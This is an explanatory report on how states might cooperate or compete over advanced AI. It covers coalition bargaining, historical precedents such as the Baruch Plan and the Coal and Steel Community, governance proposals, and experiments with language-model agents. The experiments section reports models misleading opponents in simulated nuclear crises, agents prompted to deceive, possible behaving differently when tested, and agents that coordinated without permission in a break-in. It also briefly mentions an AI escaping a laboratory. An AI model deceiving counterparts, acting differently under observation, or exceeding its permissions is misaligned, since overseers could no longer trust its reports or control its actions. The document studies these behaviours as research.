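A state can also delay its choice, or align with different powers on different issues. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds South Korea, Singapore and India doing this while trying to broker agreement between rival systems of AI regulation. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Such hedging may be getting harder. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter tells countries that they can't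 combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, though it is unclear whether Washington will send it.

Other states supply something that both superpowers need. Europe, Japan and South Korea provide the chipmaking machines, materials and memory that American AI depends on. Suppose supplier C can create a benefit worth 1 with either A or B, and A and B can create nothing without C. In the core, C gets everything, because if A kept any share, C and B could do better without A. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares a core of this kind with the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds across every order in which the players could join. The Shapley value gives C two-thirds and A and B one-sixth each.

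C's strength comes from competition between its customers. If A and B agreed not to outbid each other, C could no longer play one against the other. A settlement between the United States and China could weaken suppliers in this way, and new factories in either country could also weaken them. European analysts disagree with Brookings about how openly to use this leverage while it lasts. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) presents Europe's supply chokepoints as a deterrent against both superpowers. Brookings warns that using such positions to exert pressure would invite a confrontation.

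### Could middle powers act as a bloc?

At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that democratic middle powers could work together to counter the breakdown of the world order (Emerson, 2026, *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*). *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes the most ambitious plan for AI, which resembles Nordhaus's club but has much heavier penalties. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, penalties would grow from targeted sanctions to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence.

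The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so that early members would not have to confront a superpower before they were large enough to influence it. The plan's supporters hope that each new member would then encourage others to join, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

A simple calculation shows how this could work or fail. Suppose each superpower gains 12 by staying out but loses 0.3 for each percent of the world economy in the coalition. The coalition then needs 40 percent of the world economy to persuade either one to join. A coalition with 25 percent falls short, but if one superpower joined and added 20 percent, the total would be 45 percent and the other superpower would do better to join. If the gain from staying out were 24, the coalition would need 80 percent, which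 is impossible if the superpower itself accounts for a quarter of the world economy. The plan acknowledges this limit and warns that even complete isolation may not deter a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach.

The coalition would also have to survive attempts to break it up. The United States could offer one member better terms, just as C could tempt B away from A in the earlier example. Brookings expects Washington to respond even to a modest middle-power effort, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships. Europe still relies on American security guarantees, and many countries depend on trade with China, as Semafor notes. The coalition might be easier to defend as fair if its penalties applied to dangerous conduct by any state. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that export controls aimed at particular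 states undermine the legitimacy of the international control system.

Brookings recommends the smaller aim of preserving some independent capacity and a choice of suppliers through shared computing, research and public purchasing. This is more realistic and would make members harder to coerce, but it would not stop either superpower from building superintelligence.

### When two powers settle for everyone

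Two leading states might agree more easily if they left everybody else out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could promise, before either knows who will win, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could gain, because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources may be worth more to a state than a 20 percent chance of all of them. But a third state would have no guarantee unless the two chose to include it.

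MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes an executive council that would start with the United States and China and could add members later. The draft's stated reason is that fewer parties can respond faster. Speed matters if a breakout leaves little time to act, but the council could also write rules that suit only its members.

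Voting rules affect who can be left out. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that divide a total of 300 by majority vote. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them could then vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. A new majority can overturn any division in this way. Requiring unanimity protects every state from being outvoted, but it also lets any state hold out for more.

Giving each of the two leading powers a veto makes the result stable, but it may be worse for everyone else. Suppose five states are dividing 100 units, and a decision needs both leaders and at least one of the other three. If one of the three asks for 10, the leaders can turn to another that will accept less, so the only stable divisions leave all three with nothing. If the three commit to voting as a bloc, the leaders can't decide anything without them, and the bloc can insist on a share. Smaller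 states therefore gain more from voting together than from having separate votes, because the leaders can replace any one of those votes with another.

Side payments can make it worthwhile to include a state, although Nordhaus leaves them out of his club because bargaining over them can reopen the whole deal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how states outside an initial agreement can win such payments. Stafford and Trager recount that by the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without the bomb. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers. The final version, approved by the UN General Assembly in 1968, promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to eventual disarmament.

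The objectors had leverage because several of them could have built a bomb within years. Most states can make no comparable threat in an AI race. The objectors did win better terms, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons, so the inequality they had objected to remained.

Exit rights can help or harm smaller states. In the opening example, three states could not find a stable way to divide 120 because any pair could leave and secure 90. If leaving reduced a pair's total by 10, perhaps through lost access to shared chips, an equal split would be barely stable, since each pair would get 80 either way. That loss would discourage two leaders from abandoning the third state, but it would also make it harder for the third to leave if the leaders later changed the terms. A right to leave is valuable only to a state that would still have useful assets outside, such as its own data centres or a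 place in the chip supply chain. If a common enforcer could stop any group from leaving, a small state would have to rely on its vote and the enforcer's restraint.

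## What have experiments with AI agents found?

Researchers can now use the games that theorists study to test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, cooperate when theory says they could. Recent models usually defect when nothing enforces a deal, cooperate much more when the rules enforce one, and often escalate when they play national leaders in a crisis.

### Agents that read each other's code

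Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested program equilibrium with real models. To see whether models can follow strategic code, they first showed 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It still scored 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

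This is much weaker than the proof that FairBot requires, but it works on ordinary code not written with proofs in mind. However, the programs came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had not tried to fool a reader, as a rival state might.

In the second part of the study, agents running Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote programs for both sides of a game. Each program could read the other's code as it played. There were ten runs of ten stages each, and each stage lasted ten rounds. After each stage, both agents saw the results and could rewrite their programs. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

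Agents told to deceive gained only moderately from the cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a harder game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, agents that only maximised their payoff displaced both kinds. As the theory would suggest, being able to read code therefore did not determine which outcome the agents reached.

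The programs also examined each other's code most in the first stage, and later relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, many ended up with variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Much of their cooperation may have come from repetition, which would not help two states facing a single, irreversible decision.

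*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine strategies written as short plain-language documents instead of code. The strategies took turns deciding whether to split a sum with another strategy or keep it all. Each time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and judged what the deciding strategy would do. Strategies that shared only with cooperators did best. But two of them kept everything when paired with each other, even though both were meant to protect cooperation. One punished strategies that shared with exploiters, and the other punished strategies that took from those that always shared. AI systems with different ideas of fair enforcement could clash in the same way.

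Glass's game favours cooperation, because a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. The language model acted only as a referee, so the result is better evidence about the strategies than about how a model would choose to behave.

### Which rules made agents cooperate?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

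The researchers then tested versions of the games with different rules. In one, models played the same partner repeatedly. In another, they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. In a third, players could let a mediator, a program with a published plan, decide for them. For example, the mediator might cooperate on everyone's behalf if all the players delegated to it, but defect on behalf of those who delegated if anyone didn't. In the last version, players could sign a contract to pay one another depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

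The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The scale runs from 0 percent, the payoff when everyone defects, to 100 percent, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the game | All six models equally common | After higher-scoring models became more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with a detailed record that includes partners' earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
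| Changing partners, with a simpler record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | Almost 100% |

Without any added rule, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used extended reasoning. The models cooperated more when cooperation was to their advantage, and most of the justifications in their written reasoning were based on self-interest.

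Across the four games that Tewolde and colleagues tested, AI models achieved only 59 percent of the possible gain from cooperation when play was repeated, although in theory repetition should have been enough to sustain cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If each player threatens to defect forever once the other defects, both do at least as well by cooperating when the chance of another round is 50 percent or more. The researchers set that chance at 80 percent. The models did much worse when they changed partners, which is discouraging for agreements that depend on many states tracking one another's reputations.

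Contracts worked best because they removed the incentive to defect. If both players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the other player gets 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the transfers cancel out and each still gets 1. Each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

But the software running the game collected these payments automatically and made sure the mediator followed its published plan. Rival states have no such authority above them. The experiment therefore suggests that AI agents could design and accept a good deal if somebody else enforced it, but it doesn't show that they could build the enforcer.

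Even in a trust dilemma, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better of the two equilibria. Similar mistakes could cause an agreement between two AI systems to fail even when it served both systems' goals.

### Sharing a resource over many rounds

GovSim, a 2024 experiment, tested whether groups of five AI agents could share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, without taking so much that it collapsed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models preserved the resource, and that most failed because they did not work out the long-term effects of how much they took.

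Newer agents can write their own laws but may still fail to prevent collapse. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery. They choose how much to catch, discuss possible rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for taking too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. The fishery has more than enough for all five agents in one version, just enough in another and too little in the third. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted them down. Extended reasoning helped somewhat, as did a treasury that the researchers had filled in advance.

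These agents could talk and punish, but neither ability was enough for them to coordinate. Coalitions of states face some of the same difficulty, because a law that saves the group may ruin one of the members voting on it.

An agent may also have to spend its own resources to punish a cheat. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could pay to punish members that did not contribute to a common fund. Models built for extended reasoning more often opted out and left the punishing to others, which lowered their own payoffs as well as the group's. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws on this and similar work to conclude that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. Contracts may have done so well in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues because no agent had to volunteer to enforce them.

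### Models in command during a crisis

The simulations that most resemble great-power rivalry have produced the least cooperation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight agents act for fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

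*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave newer models a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both models assessed the situation in private and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

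At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a feature that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Communication did not prevent escalation, partly because the models used it to mislead. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Once it was taking stronger action, it exceeded its announcements in 60 to 70 percent of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust. If real systems behaved like this, a system's good record on minor agreements would be poor evidence that it would keep a major one.

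Threats of punishment also tended to backfire. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves, including threats, for which the opponent's response could be observed. The opponent backed down after only a quarter of them.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it usually showed restraint and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won six out of eight. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a government that had tested its system only in slow-moving crises could badly misjudge how the system would behave in a fast one.

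Payne's design probably encouraged conflict. Every game ended with a winner, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. Models may behave differently when both sides could gain from a settlement. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that the games were all in English, and the language of a prompt may affect how restrained a model is.

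*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found the same sensitivity to framing in more recent models, using a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, but by very different amounts. On the study's escalation measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.073 to 0.207, GPT-5.4 from 0.066 to 0.135, and Claude Opus 4.7 only from 0.061 to 0.077.

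### Does it matter who built the models?

Payne's three games between copies of the same model don't clearly support the idea that copies cooperate more easily because each can predict the other by examining itself. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, in the only game of the tournament with no nuclear use. Two copies of Claude escalated quickly, and their game ended in seven turns. The comparison is weak because each pair played only once, in different scenarios, but it suggests that pairing a model with itself can reinforce its existing tendencies, including aggression.

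Results from GovSim support the same conclusion. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that all five agents in a group ran on the same model, and most of those groups still destroyed their resource.

Agents from one developer can coordinate in some circumstances. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents had coordinated without permission in the Hugging Face break-in. Those agents did not have opposing owners, so the case provides little evidence about rival national systems.

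Tewolde and colleagues paired American and Chinese models, with Alibaba's Qwen playing against all the others. Qwen achieved 78 percent of the possible gain when contracts were available, close to the 80 percent average for all six models. With a mediator it achieved 58 percent, against an average of 70. These scores include games against copies of itself. The results show that a Chinese model and American ones can take part in the same enforced deals. Qwen was smaller and cheaper than most of its opponents, so its lower scores may have nothing to do with its country of origin.

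In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) looked for national differences more directly by asking models from four Chinese companies to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He then put the strategies into small populations where the successful ones spread, and ran each simulation 500 times. Under the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 1 percent of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average across the four companies was 5 percent, the same as for Western models in earlier work. Results therefore varied more among the Chinese companies than between China and the West.

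A change of prompt mattered more than which of the four companies made the model. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Qwen3-Max criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the share of runs that ended in an aggressive takeover rose from 1 percent to 12 percent. However, Zúñiga Bolívar didn't put Chinese and American strategies against each other, and told the models which attitude each strategy should have. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* found systematic differences in how Chinese and Western models escalated, so national origin may matter in some settings and not in others.

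Other experiments also show how much agents' behaviour depends on the prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when the prompt described a game with several rounds in which both sides could gain. Tewolde and colleagues found that models almost always defected in single games when told to maximise their own points. To separate a model's tendencies from the effect of wording, researchers need to keep the game the same and vary the instructions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this by changing how the prompt describes the agent, the game and its memory, with 30 runs for each version.

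A model can also serve a country other than the one where it was built. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) had six models choose policies for the United States in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. Although a Chinese company built Qwen, both it and Claude chose the economic option of pressing American allies to limit their trade with China. None of these experiments tested a national AI system that its government had trained to serve one country, and such a system could be much harder to redirect.

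### Simulated stakes and untested mergers

In Payne's games, nuclear war causes no real destruction, and the models aren't accountable to a real country for giving up territory. A model may treat the crisis as fiction and play a ruthless leader. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in reality. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the games can't show how likely a national AI system would be to escalate or make peace.

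The models also hold no power of their own. When agents sign a contract in a game, they can't hide a second copy of themselves, bribe an inspector or seize the computer that runs the game. The experiments therefore don't show whether a system would keep an agreement after gaining the ability to break it, which is what matters most for an agreement between rivals.

None of these experiments tested a merger of goals. *CoopEval* came closest, because its agents handed decisions to a mediator they had helped to choose. But the agents delegated only one move at a time, and each still had the goal of maximising its own points. A closer test would train two systems to pursue conflicting goals, give each control of something the other valued, and let them design a successor. Researchers would then have to measure whose goals the successor served and whether either system had kept anything back.

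## How much control have states pooled, and what is proposed for AI?

Experiments with AI agents don't test whether governments would hand real power to a body they don't control, which is the step they find hardest. In 1946 the great powers discussed doing this with the atomic bomb but failed to agree. A few groups of states have successfully pooled power for other purposes, and most proposals for AI borrow from either the 1946 talks or these groups.

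### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its scientists expected other countries to catch up. The State Department asked a board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to prevent an arms race. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would license countries to do safer work, such as research with small reactors.

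The consultants chose ownership because they didn't think inspection alone would be enough. If any country may enrich uranium for power stations, inspectors have to judge what a plant's owners intend to do with the product. Giving the Authority the sole right to enrich uranium would make every other enrichment plant a violation, so inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants across many countries. If a state seized the plants on its territory, everyone else would have a clear warning, and its rivals could respond by seizing the plants on theirs.

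Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman appointed to negotiate, presented a revised version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. It added penalties for violators and did not allow any great power to veto those penalties. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns and runs them | Each state keeps its own |
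| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up in stages, once controls work | States destroy them within three months of a ban taking effect |
| Checking | The authority's inspectors, with wide access | Left for later talks |
| Violations | International penalties, with no veto | National laws against offenders, with the veto intact |

The Soviet Union expected friends of the United States to hold a majority in the Authority, which could then interfere with Soviet industry and energy. Inspectors would open up a country that relied on secrecy. Moscow would also have to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would know how to build more. Under the Soviet proposal, Washington would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise it could not check.

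Either order of events creates the kind of commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the finished system is worth 3 to each side, an arms race is worth 1, and a side that goes first gets 0 if the other doesn't follow. A side should go first only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will follow. Smaller steps would help, since each side would have less to lose at each step, but states cannot destroy their scientists' knowledge in stages.

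Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, saw little use in Baruch's penalties. The Authority would have had no army, so punishing a great power would have meant war whether or not there was a veto. Even this radical plan would therefore have created only a joint project with a legal monopoly, not a common enforcer strong enough to overpower its largest members.

At the end of 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

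In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked for lessons in the period from 1944 to 1951. They found that radical schemes for international control of a very dangerous technology can win broad support, but the support may be shallow or cynical. Some backers may want the credit for offering a deal they expect the other side to refuse. Secrecy was important and perhaps harmful. Public opinion could push governments towards cooperation, though the public was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Technical experts mattered a great deal but needed political skill. Zaidi and Dafoe think policymaking in such a period may look more like muddling through than grand strategy.

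It is hard to say whether a better plan would have succeeded. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks, and Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Neither side behaved as though it expected an agreement. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence that shared danger does not guarantee cooperation, but weaker evidence that states would reject international ownership under better conditions.

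International control would be easier for AI than it was for atomic energy in 1946 in some ways, and harder in others. Two states lead the field today, so each has something to give up. Advanced chips might play the role that uranium played in 1946, since few factories can make them. But unlike a mine, a trained AI system can be copied and carried away, so an international authority that took over every data centre could not be certain that it held the only copy of the systems that had run there. The technology also belongs largely to private companies, while the American government already owned its bomb plants in 1946.

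### Unions that states joined willingly

Between 1787 and 1789, the American states pooled much more control than the Baruch Plan proposed. Under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. States paid late or not at all, which is the free-riding that Barrett and Nordhaus describe. Any one state could also block an amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island blocked a proposed import duty that would have given Congress an income.

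The Constitution gave the new government the power to tax people directly, raise an army and enforce its laws through its own courts. To make this acceptable, its drafters gave small states equal votes in the Senate and large states votes in the House of Representatives in proportion to their population. No amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The states also kept their militias, and the federal army of 1789 had fewer than a thousand men, so joining did not immediately leave a state helpless.

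The US Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, so no single state could stop the others. Joining was legally voluntary, but states that held out faced heavy pressure as the union grew. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, by two votes, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

There is little reason to expect the same from the United States and China. The American states shared a language and legal traditions, had recently fought on the same side, and feared the European empires around them. Their bargain also protected slavery, and the people enslaved had no say in it. It did not settle whether a state could leave. Some states later claimed that right in a civil war over slavery, and the union survived because its government could by then raise a much larger force than they could.

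The European Coal and Steel Community is closer to what rival powers might attempt. France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed in 1950 to put their coal and steel under a common High Authority. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty with them in 1951. The firms' owners kept them, but the High Authority could tax the firms' production, fine them and make rules that bound them directly. No more than two of its nine members could come from one country, and a court could overrule it.

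France and West Germany each gained something they could not easily get alone. France got secure access to German coal and a way to watch the industries that would supply a new German army. West Germany escaped one-sided Allied controls over the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, and became an equal partner. It gave up relatively little by pooling, because it did not have full control to begin with. The United States supported the project and kept troops in Europe, so neither country had to rely on the new Community for its safety. No outside power can offer the United States and China the same support and protection.

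The six member countries agreed to pool coal and steel, the materials of war, within a few years of fighting one another, but they limited the Community's powers and kept separate armies. In 1959, when coal was piling up unsold, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to control production, and the member governments refused. The same six countries had signed a treaty in 1952 to create a common European army. France had suggested the idea, but its parliament rejected the treaty in 1954.

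A third European arrangement shows that legal ownership can bring little control. Under a 1957 treaty, the European atomic energy community, Euratom, formally owns the special fissile materials in its members' civilian nuclear industries. But the firms that hold the material keep the right to use it, and the treaty excludes material for defence. An international body could likewise legally own AI systems while the governments and companies running them decided what the systems did.

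Whether states would pool AI may therefore depend on whether they see it as more like coal or more like an army. Most AI systems do commercial work, which makes AI look more like coal, but a government that expects AI to decide the next war will see it as more like an army. France pooled its coal and kept its army, but states could not easily divide AI this way, because the same system can do both commercial and military work.

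### Who would own, vote, inspect and enforce?

Proposals for AI differ mostly in their answers to these four questions. The table compares five proposals. Two are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN, the European physics laboratory, so the table lists those organizations' existing rules for them.

| Design | Who owns the systems | Who votes | Who inspects | Who enforces | Degree of joining |
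|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | States and companies, as now | A board of member states | The agency | Member states, or the UN Security Council | Shared monitoring |
| Laboratory like CERN | The laboratory | Each member has one vote | Nobody outside the laboratory | Nobody | Joint project |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium | Member states | Members, to police a ban on rival projects | Members | Joint project with common limits |
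| Intelsat model | A jointly owned organisation | Members, by size of stake | Not part of the original Intelsat | Members, through the contracts and the service they share | Joint project |
| MIRI's 2025 draft agreement | Existing owners, within limits | A council that starts with the United States and China | A technical body and national intelligence services | Members | Common limits with shared monitoring |

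The inspectorate model requires the least of states that own AI systems. The IAEA, for example, sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants to check records, seals and cameras and count the material. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, which it treats as enough for a possible bomb, within about a month. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, but the agency can't punish it. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

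AI has no obvious equivalent of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. An inspector could count chips or measure computing power, but better algorithms keep reducing how much of either a dangerous system needs. An AI inspectorate would also have to concentrate on the two strongest states, whereas the IAEA's strictest duties fall on states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers accept inspection of civilian plants that they choose.

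CERN shows that former enemies can run an expensive laboratory together. Twelve European states, including West Germany, founded it in 1954, and each member has one vote in its council whatever it pays. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. Those rules made CERN easy to join, because its findings could not help one member defeat another in war. If a laboratory for advanced AI published everything, it would give outsiders military capabilities. CERN also lets its members do their own physics research at home, so an AI laboratory with the same rules would add another competitor to the race to develop advanced AI.

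*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes to deal with this problem by banning competitors. A single, highly secure institution would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce the ban on everyone else, share the benefits among themselves and leave ordinary, narrower AI alone. The plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority and has the same advantage for inspectors, who would know that any other large project was illegal. It also has the same gap, which the paper acknowledges, in that it does not address whether the ban is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it.

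Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI would mostly serve commercial purposes, so neither the Manhattan Project nor CERN is the best comparison. Its model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and partner countries set up in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communication satellites. Members invested in it, used it and voted in proportion to their stakes.

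The voting rules let the United States lead without deciding everything alone. It began with 61 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 percent, about a third of the remaining votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's votes at 40 percent. The United States accepted less control in exchange for a global market, and its partners received a share of a technology they could not have built as quickly alone.

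A joint AI project modelled on Intelsat, the American-led satellite organisation, might suit a leader with dependent allies better than two near equals. China would be unlikely to accept a minority stake in an American-led system. The Soviet Union did not accept one in Intelsat, and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Rival satellite networks can coexist without much danger, but two joint AI projects, each led by a superpower, would still be in a race, though with fewer competitors.

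MIRI's draft agreement would leave ownership unchanged but limit what owners can do. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those above 10²². States would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. Running at half its top speed, a cluster of that size would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the banned level, so the registration threshold leaves little room for a hidden project on a single small cluster. The draft would also ban research that makes dangerous systems possible with less hardware.

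This last rule is harder to check than the limits on hardware, because researchers can have ideas anywhere. The rest of the agreement also depends on it in the long run. MIRI believes the draft would be technically sufficient with today's methods, but acknowledges that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist. If a member or an outsider broke the rules, the other members would have to act. As in 1946, the design has no force of its own to use against a superpower.

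### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but it describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene and the world does not build it until 2040. The group does not predict this outcome but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

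The agreement would slow AI mainly by holding back improvements in the algorithms AI systems use to learn, while data centres continue to grow. Ideas about AI would be public rather than kept secret by companies or governments. One argument for openness is that American secrecy would encourage China and other countries to invest more in their own research. Openness would also help outsiders judge whether a system was safe.

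Plan A spreads development across several companies and countries instead of placing it in one laboratory. As with the old argument for scattering atomic plants, this would keep any one government or company from holding the only advanced system if the agreement collapsed. Independent teams might also notice flaws that others had missed. A single laboratory would be easier to monitor, but anyone who captured it, or an AI that escaped from it, would face no comparable system.

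This matters more if the agreement is temporary. According to one reader in the discussion that followed the announcement, Plan A assumes the treaty will eventually fall apart, and so aims to slow AI only enough for safety research to get ahead. On that reading, nobody has to design a permanent institution. The plan combines common limits with some shared monitoring, which is well short of a merger.

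One critic in the same discussion argued that the plan's limits on data centres can't prevent disaster if researchers remain free to publish, because somebody may discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and American and Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then know the efficient method, and each could run it without the other finding out.

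A third reader preferred to restrict computing power and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The choice affects how long a pause could hold, because in Gan's model growing computing power shortens the time a state has to react to a breakout. Hardware is also easier to count than ideas, so a plan that restrains research while letting data centres grow relies on the limit that is harder to verify. The AI Futures Project also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which aims for a much longer delay, and one person replying in the discussion conceded that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

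### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual agreements are far more modest. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Each side can therefore want talks for reasons that have little to do with restraint.

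The first session under the new arrangement took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held the Geneva dialogue in 2024. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, led the two sides. Choosing these leaders made AI safety part of the trade relationship, where either government could use it in bargaining.

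At their Washington summit a few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the terms each government published, which are nearly identical. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, where the Chinese text uses the ordinary term, and it schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

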